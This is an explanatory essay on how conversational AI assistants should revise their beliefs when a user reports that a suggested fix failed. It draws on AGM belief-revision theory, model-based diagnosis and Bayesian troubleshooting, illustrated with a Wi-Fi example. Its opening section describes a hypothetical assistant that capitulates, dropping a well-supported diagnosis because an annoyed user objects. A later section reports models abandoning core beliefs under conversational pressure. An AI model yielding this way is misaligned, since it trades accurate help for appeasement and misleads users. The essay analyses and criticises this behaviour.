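# How conversational models revise their beliefs when users report that a solution failed

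## What a report of a failed solution asks of an assistant

Belief revision is the change an agent makes in its beliefs when it learns something that conflicts with them. It became a distinct research subject in the mid-1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), computer scientists came to it because they needed procedures for updating databases, and philosophers because they wanted to know what makes a change of mind rational.

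Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. These assistants often receive *failure reports*, which are users' statements that they tried a suggested solution and it did not work. A report may be only five words long, but the assistant has to use it to work out what to stop believing, what to keep believing and what to suggest next.

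### A laptop that will not join the network

Suppose a laptop will not join a home Wi-Fi network. The laptop may have stored the wrong password (W), its Wi-Fi driver, the software the operating system uses to control the Wi-Fi hardware, may be faulty (D), or the router may be blocking the laptop (R). The assistant lists these causes from most to least likely and advises re-entering the password. The user replies, "I tried that, still nothing."

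A coherent reply could say that the password now looks an unlikely cause and suggest reinstalling the driver next, by removing the Wi-Fi adapter from the laptop's list of devices and restarting so that the system installs the driver afresh. If that failed too, the next step would be to check the router's list of blocked devices. In this reply, the assistant has moved W down, kept D ahead of R because the user said nothing that bears on their order, and given advice that fits the new ranking. It would also be coherent to ask whether the laptop rejected the password or accepted it and then failed to connect. The user may have mistyped the password, so W is much less plausible than before but still possible. The AGM postulates, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out in 1985 as conditions on rational belief change, are the standard attempt to state exactly what is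 right about such a reply.

An assistant can revise its beliefs coherently and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose it turns out an hour later that the user had been typing the letter O instead of a zero. W was the cause, but the assistant was still right to turn to the driver when it did. That was a *warranted change*, a change of answer justified by the evidence available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct.

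In one bad reply, the assistant says it is sorry to hear that and tells the user to choose "forget this network", reconnect, and enter the password carefully, which is the old remedy in new words. This is *repetition*: proposing again, exactly or in substance, a solution that the user has already reported as a failure, without a reason to retry it. Sometimes there is a good reason. For example, if the user mentions that the router runs two networks with different passwords, it makes sense to ask them to try again with the other one. Andrew Stellman, writing for O'Reilly, calls the form of repetition familiar to programmers a "rehash loop": the developer rewords the request, and the AI tool returns the same broken code with different variable names, which fails in the same way.

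Suppose instead that the user is cross and adds that this is a waste of time. The assistant apologises, agrees that it was wrong to suspect the laptop at all, and withdraws the driver along with the password. But the user tested only the password, and the failed attempt, if anything, made the driver a more likely cause. Dropping the driver is *capitulation*, which means abandoning an answer because a user objects, when the objection is not a sufficient reason to do so. Capitulation can pass for open-mindedness because a failure report does justify some retreat, but the assistant retreats further than the evidence warrants.

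*Losing track of a ruled-out hypothesis* takes longer to show. A *ruled-out hypothesis* is an explanation that earlier evidence in the same conversation has refuted or made very improbable. The assistant correctly moves on to the driver, and the user reinstalls it and reports that the laptop is still offline. The assistant then suggests changing the router's password to something simpler and typing that into the laptop. This doesn't look much like repetition, because nobody has tried this exact step. But it can only help if a wrong password is the cause (W), and the user's earlier message had made that very improbable.

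### What the model has to go on

A language model does nothing between messages. Before each reply, it reads the *transcript*, the text of the conversation so far, from the top. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning the developer sends the full history every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes its text requests as independent and stateless. Both companies will also store a conversation on their servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still works from the old text, and OpenAI bills for all of it as input on every turn.

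The model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of such a probability. In an example from *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a model labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant "Neutral" with a log-probability of about −0.02, or 98 per cent, and gives "Positive" about −4.8, or less than 1 per cent. An experimenter studying belief change can use these scores to check whether "still nothing" made advice about the password less probable, even when the model gives that advice anyway.

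The conversation does not alter the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that companies freeze the weights at release, that praise in a chat does not change them, and that what a product calls its memory is text in a separate database that the model can consult. Some experimental designs are exceptions, such as Google's Titans, in which a small module beside the main model updates its own weights as it runs. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, contrasts today's practice with one in which every correction from a user would change the model. With an ordinary assistant, a failure report can make a difference only if it is in the text the model reads. If the user opens a new chat the next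 morning, with no memory feature switched on, and describes the same laptop, the assistant will probably start with the password again, which is the right place to start given the information it has.

The *harness* is the software around a model that builds its transcript, runs its actions and returns the results. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), its jobs include deciding what the model sees, what tools it may call and how to recover from failures. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces these to the single aim of giving the model at every step everything useful "and nothing irrelevant or misleading". In the laptop case, a harness with access to the machine could attempt the connection itself and put the system's error message into the transcript, which would be much more informative than "still nothing".

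A harness can also lose information. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes compaction, in which the model summarises its context so that a long task can continue. If the summary omits the failed password attempt, the model can't know about it. Reasoning can also be lost. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the ranking of W, D and R might appear only in that reasoning. According to OpenAI's documentation, a developer who manages the history by hand has to send the reasoning back with the next request, and only some models can use reasoning from earlier turns. An assistant that settled on "driver next" without telling the user may therefore have to work out the ranking again.

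Most conversations about a laptop are short enough to fit entirely within a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. Stellman attributed rehash loops partly to this limit, and gave its size as usually a few thousand tokens. That explanation is out of date. Transformer reports windows of one to two million tokens at several companies, enough to hold a Wi-Fi conversation hundreds of times over.

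More often, the trouble is that a message is in the transcript but doesn't have the effect it should. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a paper on repairing conversations that have gone off course, separates the raw history from the assistant's *working state*, the set of constraints the assistant has drawn from that history. In its example, a user searching for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant should rule out every earlier departure. If the assistant later proposes a flight and the user rejects it, the working state needs repair. The paper is mainly about assistants that have wrongly ruled out the flight the user wanted. In the laptop case, the assistant can make the opposite error and keep W as a possibility after the user has reported on it. The cases also differ because a traveller who rejects a flight has settled the matter, whereas a user who says that re-entering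 the password didn't work has supplied evidence that the assistant must still interpret.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks whose details arrived over several messages. In one version, the user suggested a change and then rejected it. In a shopping problem, for instance, the user wants four bags, considers two, and stays with four, so the answer is still $300. Including the rejected change lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points on average, compared with the same conversation without it, and the new errors often contained the rejected content. Chen and colleagues call this "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion. The users in these tasks were changing their requirements rather than reporting what had happened, so the finding applies to failure reports only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. By the time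 the user says "I tried that, still nothing", the assistant has named the password as the most likely cause and explained how to re-enter it, so the conversation contains much more text pointing to the password than the five words against it.

### In what sense an assistant believes anything

For the purposes of failure reports, an assistant's *beliefs* are the commitments that show in its answers and advice. If it tells the user to reinstall the driver because the driver is the most likely remaining cause, it has committed itself to that claim, and the user can judge its later messages against that claim. In this sense, we can say that an assistant ranks causes and drops beliefs without taking a view on whether it has any inner experience.

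Even this thin notion of belief would be useless if a model's answers were inconsistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested their consistency in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, guessing who is the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked the model sixteen questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds. If the model acts as though it has a belief about the case, an observer should be able to estimate a single degree of belief from some of its answers and use it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions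 for weaker models were much less accurate.

That is decent support for describing models, at least strong ones, as having beliefs, but it is not yet evidence that they revise those beliefs well. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions, and a model could answer sixteen questions about one patient consistently and still revise its beliefs poorly when told that a solution failed.

In another test, two models reasoned about the same case several times and, after each stretch of reasoning, gave a probability repeatedly. About half the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning the model was continuing from. Beliefs in this sense therefore depend partly on the model's weights and partly on the text in its context, and a failure report can change only the text.

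The philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished what an agent is committed to believe from what it actually believes. Theorists of belief revision usually represent an agent by a *belief set*, the sentences the agent is committed to. The set is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its sentences. Nobody has drawn every conclusion from what they believe, so Levi took the set to describe an agent's commitments rather than its actual beliefs. *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (Levi 1999) gives the example of Jones, who believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if this has not occurred to him. When it does occur to him, he comes to believe something he was already committed to, so his commitments do not change. Levi also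 separates being disposed to give the right answer from actually giving it, so Jones can believe something without ever having said it.

The assistant can be in Jones's position. Suppose it has said that the cause must be the password, the driver or the router, and after two failure reports it has accepted that neither the password nor the driver is to blame. It is now committed to the router being the cause, whether or not its next message says so. If that message goes back to the password, the assistant has failed to keep to its own commitments, and an observer can tell this from the transcript alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer can write the assistant's earlier messages, so a model, unlike Jones, may inherit commitments from advice it never gave. The user sees one continuous conversation and will still expect the model to honour them.

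Levi attributed people's lapses to failures of memory, limited computational capacity and emotional disturbance, and thought that a rational agent has a duty to do better. His theory sets a standard and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, objects that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment helps bring about the matching belief, and that Levi's opponents would not grant him this. Experimenters can test whether commitments have this effect in a language model. When an assistant writes "so the password is not the problem", that sentence becomes part of the transcript, and an experimenter can compare the assistant's suggestions three turns later with and without it.

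## Revising once: what the AGM postulates require

The AGM theory describes a single change of belief. An agent holds a belief set and receives one new sentence, and the theory limits which belief sets the agent may hold afterwards. It models revision as a function that takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a new belief set, and it does not represent time or conversation.

### Adding, removing and revising

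Let K be the belief set, and let Cn(X) be everything that follows logically from the sentences in X. Since K already contains all its own consequences, K = Cn(K). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three ways to change K:

- *Expansion*, written K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. The result is Cn(K ∪ {p}): the old beliefs, p, and whatever follows from them together.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p without asserting its negation, ¬p. Other beliefs often have to go as well, because p would otherwise follow from what is left.
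- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Expansion goes badly when K already contains ¬p. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would end up believing every sentence in the language. Revision avoids this by removing ¬p first. The *Levi identity*, named after Isaac Levi, defines it as a contraction followed by an expansion:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

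Contraction has to come before expansion. An agent that first added a belief contradicting its existing ones would end up with the only inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence, and it could not tell from that set what it used to believe.

### Which belief has to go

Suppose the assistant in the Wi-Fi example has committed itself to four sentences:

- W: a wrong stored password is what keeps the laptop offline.
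- C: the user re-enters the password correctly.
- If W and C, then J, where J is "the laptop joins the network".
- W or D or R: the cause is the password, the driver or the router.

Theorists call such a list a *belief base*, a set of basic beliefs from which the rest of the belief set follows. W, C and the conditional together imply J, so the assistant is committed to believing that the fix works.

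The user's "I tried that, still nothing" amounts to ¬J. To revise by ¬J, the assistant must first contract by J. Deleting J alone isn't enough, because W, C and the conditional together still imply it. The assistant has to give up one of these three, so the minimal sets of basic beliefs to drop are {W}, {C} and {if W and C, then J}. The list of causes can stay because it isn't used to derive J.

Each choice leads to a different reply. If the assistant drops W and adds ¬J, it still believes C and the conditional, and together these three beliefs imply that W is false. The cause must then be the driver or the router, and the assistant suggests reinstalling the driver. If it drops C, it follows that the user mistyped, and the assistant can reasonably suggest retyping the password more carefully. If it drops the conditional, it keeps both W and C and has to suppose that the laptop has a second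 fault.

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson built contraction from *remainders*, the largest subsets of the agent's beliefs that do not imply the sentence it is giving up. A *selection function* picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the beliefs they all contain. The four sentences above have three remainders, each missing one belief. (The full belief set has many more.) If the assistant can't decide between W and C, it picks both the remainder without W and the one without C, and so loses both beliefs. After adding ¬J, it believes that either the password was not the cause or the user mistyped it, but it doesn't know which. It should then ask whether the laptop rejected the password.

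*Entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, determines which remainders are better. The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first. Gärdenfors, who proposed the idea, thought that laws of nature should usually outlast single facts because they explain more. But a more general belief is not always more entrenched. *Belief Revision in a Nutshell* (Testa, 2024) borrows Gärdenfors's example of someone who believes that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden and that Sweden is in Europe. The bird turns out to be black. Giving up the generalisation about swans would be much less odd than concluding that Sweden is not in Europe. In the laptop case, the conditional reflects how passwords work on any network, whereas W was a guess.

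The exact rule is that an agent giving up p keeps q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. The disjunction "p or q" is logically equivalent to "if not p, then q", so the assistant keeps C if it holds "if the laptop stays offline, the user still typed the password correctly" more firmly than it held J. It drops W because it does not hold "if the laptop stays offline, the stored password was still the cause" more firmly than it held J.

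### Replies that break the postulates

The AGM postulates are conditions that any rational revision must meet, whatever the agent's ordering. Six are basic and two, superexpansion and subexpansion, are supplementary. In the table, ∈ means "is a member of", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∧ means "and".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
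| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adopts nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the new information imply together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent adds it and gives nothing up. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent does not end up contradicting itself unless the new information is itself a contradiction. |
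| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing that revising by p and then adding q would not. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits with what the agent believes after learning p, learning both together loses nothing by comparison. |

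An operation satisfies the six basic postulates exactly when some selection of remainders produces it. It satisfies all eight exactly when some entrenchment ordering determines that selection. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) stresses that the postulates are standards of rationality, so a person or program that violates one does not refute the theory.

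An assistant that answers "still nothing" with "Great, you should be online now" ignores the report and violates the success postulate. It violates consistency if it accepts that the laptop is offline and, in the same message, explains how to print over the laptop's new Wi-Fi connection. An assistant might also grant that the user typed the password correctly, that this would have fixed the connection if a wrong password were the cause, and that the laptop is still offline, yet still treat a wrong password as a possible cause. That violates closure, because what the assistant has granted implies that W is false.

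Inclusion and vacuity constrain revision only when the new information is consistent with what the assistant already believes. Suppose the user mentions that the laptop is three years old. If the assistant then concludes that the Wi-Fi card has died, it violates inclusion, unless it already believed something that links age to dead cards. If it instead abandons its diagnosis, it violates vacuity. An assistant violates extensionality if it suggests the driver when the user writes "the laptop is still offline" but the router when the user writes "the laptop is still not online".

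The supplementary postulates apply when one message contains two facts. If the user reports the failure and adds that a phone works on the same network, the assistant should hold the same beliefs as if it had revised by the failure and then simply added the fact about the phone. A series of messages needs further conditions, because each message may also change the entrenchment ordering.

The AGM postulates allow an assistant to respond to a failure report that contradicts its beliefs by forgetting everything else the user has said, such as which operating system the laptop runs. The Stanford entry describes an operation that keeps only p and its consequences whenever p contradicts K, and otherwise just expands K with p. This operation satisfies the postulates. Minimal change is a guiding idea of the theory, but the postulates enforce very little of it when there is a conflict.

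In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed an extra condition under which the agent divides its beliefs into parts that share no vocabulary and changes only the parts that the new information bears on. News about the password would then leave beliefs about the operating system unchanged. Parikh's condition is compatible with the AGM postulates, but it can protect too many beliefs. The closed belief set doesn't record that J was derived from W and C, so the condition would protect W from the failure report. Dividing the list of basic beliefs instead avoids this problem, because the conditional in that list connects J to W and C.

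### Giving up a belief and getting it back

Contraction has six basic postulates of its own. The most disputed is *recovery*:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

An agent that gives up p and then adds it again must get back everything it believed at the start. This requirement is meant to prevent needless losses, and the result often seems right. For example, someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket, and then believes it again, seems to be back where she was.

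A counterexample to recovery involves Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then explains that the book is a historical novel, and the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe only that she had a child. Under recovery, however, the reader must also believe again that she had a son and a daughter, even though the only source for this was the novel.

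The belief that Cleopatra had a son returns along with "Cleopatra had a child" only because the contraction kept "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and the only grounds for that conditional were in the novel. A belief base avoids this problem. If the reader's basic beliefs are just "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", giving up "she had a child" removes both, and no conditional remains to bring them back.

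Doing without recovery is harder when belief sets must stay closed. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's *severe withdrawal* does so, but it can also remove unrelated beliefs. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, at least one of these beliefs could not be given up without losing the other. The Stanford entry lists finding a plausible contraction without recovery as an open problem.

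The dispute over recovery matters little for failure reports. When the assistant gives up J, recovery makes it keep conditionals of the form "if J, then …". In classical logic these all follow from ¬J, which the assistant adds next, so keeping them doesn't change its final beliefs. Recovery can mislead an assistant only when the assistant removes a belief without replacing it, for instance because the user takes back an earlier statement. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines this situation in language models.

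### How well the theory fits a language model

The AGM agent is an idealisation because it believes every consequence of its beliefs, which no finite reasoner does. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) reports that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. The idealisation is less of a problem if a belief set records what an agent is committed to believing, as Levi held. A fair test should therefore stick to consequences that are easy to derive, such as the step from "typed correctly, still offline" to "not the password".

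A more serious limit for troubleshooting is that the postulates do not identify which belief is at fault. Dropping W, C or the conditional can each be correct, depending on the entrenchment ordering, and Almeida and Casals find that the theory gives little guidance on where that ordering should come from. An assistant that ranks W far too high could satisfy every postulate and still give poor advice. The Success postulate is also contestable, since users can be wrong about what they tried.

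The theory also assumes that the world does not change while the agent learns about it. Suppose someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If she learns that there is a book, she should conclude that there is no magazine. But if she learns that somebody has since put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may still be there. Theorists call this second case, in which the world has changed, *updating*. A user who follows the assistant's advice changes the laptop, so W must refer to the cause before the attempt and J to the connection after it. Camargo points out that traditional AGM also leaves out beliefs about one's own beliefs. An apology such as "I was wrong about the password" therefore falls outside the theory, and an experimenter has to examine what the assistant now claims about the laptop instead.

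To test a postulate on a language model, the experimenter needs a stand-in for the belief set K, and the obvious choice is the model's answers to direct questions. Each question adds to the transcript, so it is best to ask each one in a separate copy of the conversation. To test extensionality, the experimenter could send "the laptop is still offline" to one copy and "the laptop is still not online" to another, then compare the model's next suggestions. Because the model's tokens are chosen partly at random, the experimenter must also repeat the same wording many times to see how much the suggestions vary when the wording doesn't change. To test vacuity, the experimenter would send an irrelevant fact that is consistent with the model's beliefs, and the model should keep its diagnosis.

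Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested extensionality on forecasts, though without a revision step. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3 per cent, but at 10 per cent when the question was whether the death toll would "reach four figures". They also checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100 per cent, and whether a narrower event ever got a higher probability than a wider one. With each question in a separate chat, almost every pairing of model and rule produced violations more than half the time. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation, however small. Even so, the violations across separate chats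 are a reason for caution when comparing copies of a transcript, because the model's answer in one copy is not part of the context in the other.

The evidence for a stable entrenchment ordering is mixed. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) presented models with 1,709 observations that clashed with general facts, most of them scientific. When GPT-4 had to choose the better explanation, it protected the general fact 79.5 per cent of the time, by blaming unusual conditions or a mistaken observation. When it had to choose which statement to revise, it protected the general fact only 15.6 per cent of the time. In one case, it chose to revise the belief that the kidney is in the abdomen rather than the claim that nobody had made a mistake in observing one. A single ordering should favour the same belief in both tasks, so either GPT-4 had no such ordering or the form of the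 question overrode it.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have the problem. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on beliefs that should be about as entrenched as any, including 2 + 2 = 4. In some conversations, models reversed or suspended these beliefs without being given any specific counterevidence, though some newer models held out for longer. These examples don't show how common such conversations are. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports little exact coherence, but also that statements with similar support can differ systematically in stability, and that different models largely agree on which ones are fragile. These models may therefore have something like entrenchment, as distinct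 from confidence.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, question whether models have revisable beliefs at all. Model editing usually means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. A model trained on the text of many authors may only simulate agents, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. It may instead be more like a database, whose inconsistencies are the fault of the people who built it. They also argue that training never teaches models to revise beliefs, because the training text and the human ratings that developers use afterwards are static, so nothing forces the model to take in new information over time.

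They trained a small model on a partly invented world in which, for example, a person's place of education made some occupations likelier than others. They then edited single facts and compared the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which follows the rules of probability exactly. The model learned the edited facts perfectly, but when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, it got that answer right 1 per cent of the time. Changing one woman's place of education, for instance, should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model failed to make that update.

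The 1 per cent figure is about editing weights, which a failure report does not change. The doubts about belief also apply to conversation, though I think with less force. An edit comes with no context, which Hase and colleagues count as a problem in itself, whereas a failure report comes in a transcript where the assistant has already made claims. Even if the model only simulates the assistant as a character, that character's commitments can be read in the transcript.

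*Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that a model's probabilities attach to tokens, not propositions, so it is unclear how strongly the model believes anything. The AGM postulates require only knowing whether a model believes each sentence, but many later tests rely on degrees of belief, and their results are fairly reassuring. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models came closer to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing probabilities in light of evidence. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. However, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that in medical diagnosis tasks, stated probabilities often failed to capture everything that affected the model's decisions,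 although the shortfall was small for the strongest models.

Filbry and colleagues reply most directly to the claim that models never learned to revise. They invented classes of protein, gave models a starting probability for each class and the exact chances of every experimental result, and asked for new probabilities after a result. In one case the correct figure for the leading class was 96.7 per cent. A Gemma 4 model answered 64.3 per cent without reasoning and 96.7 per cent with it. This problem was easier than most failure reports, because a user with a broken laptop will not supply the chances of every result. Also, Hase and colleagues were looking for revision in the weights, while much of the revision here took place in the text the model wrote before answering.

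## What exactly a failed attempt refutes

When an assistant advises re-entering the Wi-Fi password, it predicts that the laptop will then join the network. The prediction rests on four assumptions: a wrong password is the cause, entering the right one fixes the problem, the user types it correctly, and the user reads the result correctly. If the user writes "still nothing", at least one of these is false, but the message doesn't show which. The last assumption is easy to forget, but a user who checks the Wi-Fi icon before the laptop has finished connecting may report a failure even though the fix worked.

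### Duhem's problem

Philosophers call this Duhem's problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only the whole group of hypotheses behind the prediction. In one of his examples, from optics, Franz Neumann had assumed that light in a polarised ray vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two beams meeting in a certain way should produce light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener's conclusion also depended on his other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone willing to measure brightness by potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

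Duhem separated experiments that test a theory from experiments "of application", which rely on accepted theory to get something done, such as lighting a bulb. Re-entering a password is an application. The assistant has to treat the attempt as a test, but the user only wanted to get online and probably didn't note what they typed or what the screen showed.

Duhem also compared a watchmaker with a doctor. The watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but the doctor can't dissect the patient and has to work from symptoms that affect the whole body. Duhem thought the physicist was in the doctor's position. A troubleshooting assistant is often closer to the watchmaker, because it can have the user test parts separately. For example, it can ask the user to join the same network from a phone with the same password, which tests the password without involving the laptop's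 driver.

### Diagnosis as a search for broken assumptions

In the 1980s, computer scientists turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure, now called model-based diagnosis. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a logical description of a system (SD), a list of its components and an observation (OBS). The description says how each component c behaves as long as it is not abnormal, written ¬AB(c). If the observation contradicts the assumption that every component is normal, there is something to diagnose. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set Δ of components for which

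SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

is consistent. In words, the observation makes sense if the components in Δ are faulty and all the others are sound, and no smaller part of Δ would do. Without the demand for a minimal set, "everything is broken" would usually count as a diagnosis.

Reiter finds the diagnoses using *conflict sets*, which are sets of components that cannot all be normal given the observation. He proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set. These sets are called minimal *hitting sets*.

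The components need not be physical parts. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, allow processes and even steps in an inference, so the user's typing can be a component too. Before the user tries anything, the laptop is offline, and this gives the conflict set {password, driver, router}. The minimal hitting sets are {password}, {driver} and {router}, the three causes the assistant began with. The failed attempt adds the conflict set {typing, driver, router}, because correct typing, a sound driver and a willing router would have put the laptop online whatever password it had stored before. The minimal hitting sets are now:

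- {driver}
- {router}
- {password, typing}

The attempt has therefore refuted "the password was wrong and everything else was fine". If the remedy was suitable and the report is accurate, the password could still have been wrong only if the user also made a typing error, such as typing the letter O instead of a zero. Adding those two assumptions as components gives two more diagnoses, {password, remedy} and {password, report}, so any of the four assumptions behind the prediction could be false.

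De Kleer and Williams use the example of a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. Multipliers 1 and 2 feed the first adder, multipliers 2 and 3 feed the second, and both adders should output 12. The first outputs 10, so the likely suspects are that adder and the two multipliers feeding it. If each component in the circuit has a 1 per cent chance of failing, each suspect has a 0.323 probability of being the only faulty component. The second adder is then found to output 12. A fault in multiplier 2 alone would have made this output wrong too, so multiplier 2 remains a suspect only alongside another fault that hides its effect. The probability rises to 0.478 for both the first adder and multiplier 1. A correct reading can thus be as informative as a wrong one, so an assistant has good reason to ask what still works.

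This system never restores a candidate it has eliminated. That is safe for a circuit because de Kleer and Williams assume that measured values are correct and do not change. Users' reports are less reliable, and an assistant that treated one failed attempt as final could not reconsider the password when the user noticed the typo. It needs to lower the password's probability without setting it to zero.

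### How far the password falls

Suppose the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.6 for the password (W), 0.3 for the driver (D) and 0.1 for the router (R), and that users re-enter a password correctly 80 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and we assume for now that re-entering the password correctly always fixes the problem if W is true. Under Bayes' theorem, the new probability of each cause is its starting probability multiplied by the chance of a failure if that cause is the true one, divided by the total of these products. If W is true, the attempt fails only when the user mistypes, which has a probability of 0.2. If D or R is true, it always fails. The products are therefore 0.12, 0.3 and 0.1, which total 0.52.

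| Cause | At the start | After the failed attempt | After a second, checked attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (password) | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.015 |
| D (driver) | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| R (router) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

These products are also the weights of the three diagnoses above, since {password, typing} has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2. The driver remains three times as likely as the router throughout, because neither failure is evidence for one over the other.

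How far W falls depends a lot on how well users carry out the advice. If only half of them got it right, W and D would tie at 0.43, and if fewer did, the password would remain the most likely cause even after the failure. So many errors are unlikely with a short password but more plausible with a fix that takes a dozen steps in an unfamiliar menu, so an assistant should be slower to move on after that kind of fix fails. Mistaken reports matter less. If one user in twenty whose laptop did connect reported a failure anyway, W would end at 0.26 instead of 0.23.

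The last column of the table assumes that the assistant asks the user to try again, this time making the password visible while typing and comparing it with the label on the router. Suppose this check is 95 per cent reliable, and that a mistake on the first attempt doesn't make one on the second more likely. If the checked attempt also fails, the weight of W drops from 0.12 to 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006, and its probability drops to about 0.015.

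That figure holds only if the errors are independent. If half of the users who went wrong had read an out-of-date label, comparing the password with the same label wouldn't help them, and W would still be 0.14 after the second failure, about nine times higher. Trying the same password on a phone would catch this error, because an out-of-date password would fail there too.

### Choosing the next step

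It may be better to try a quick step with a modest chance of success before addressing the most likely cause. Typing a password, for example, takes less time than reinstalling a driver. Breese and Heckerman (2013) give a rule for ordering repairs in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, which first appeared in 1996. They had developed the rule with Koos Rommelse the year before. It is to carry out repairs in descending order of p/c, where p is the probability that a repair will get the device working and c is its cost.

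The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring steps, i and j. Let q be the probability that all earlier steps fail and the user reaches this pair. Trying i and then j has an expected cost of q·cᵢ + (q − pᵢ)·cⱼ, since the user needs j only if i fails. The reverse order has an expected cost of q·cⱼ + (q − pⱼ)·cᵢ. The first expression is smaller exactly when pᵢ/cᵢ is larger than pⱼ/cⱼ. Any plan that breaks the rule therefore contains two neighbouring steps that the user would do better to swap. For a part that the user can inspect before repairing it, c is the cost of the inspection. The repair doesn't affect the order, because the user does it only if the part is faulty.

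The table below applies the rule after the first failed attempt. The times are assumptions. The other assumptions are that users always carry out the driver and router steps correctly and that, for the unchanged repeat, nine in ten users who made a mistake the first time would repeat it.

| Next step | Chance of success | Minutes | Chance per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-enter the password with a check | 0.22 | 3 | 0.073 |
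| Reinstall the driver | 0.58 | 10 | 0.058 |
| Look at the router's list of blocked devices | 0.19 | 5 | 0.038 |
| Re-enter the password exactly as before | 0.02 | 2 | 0.012 |

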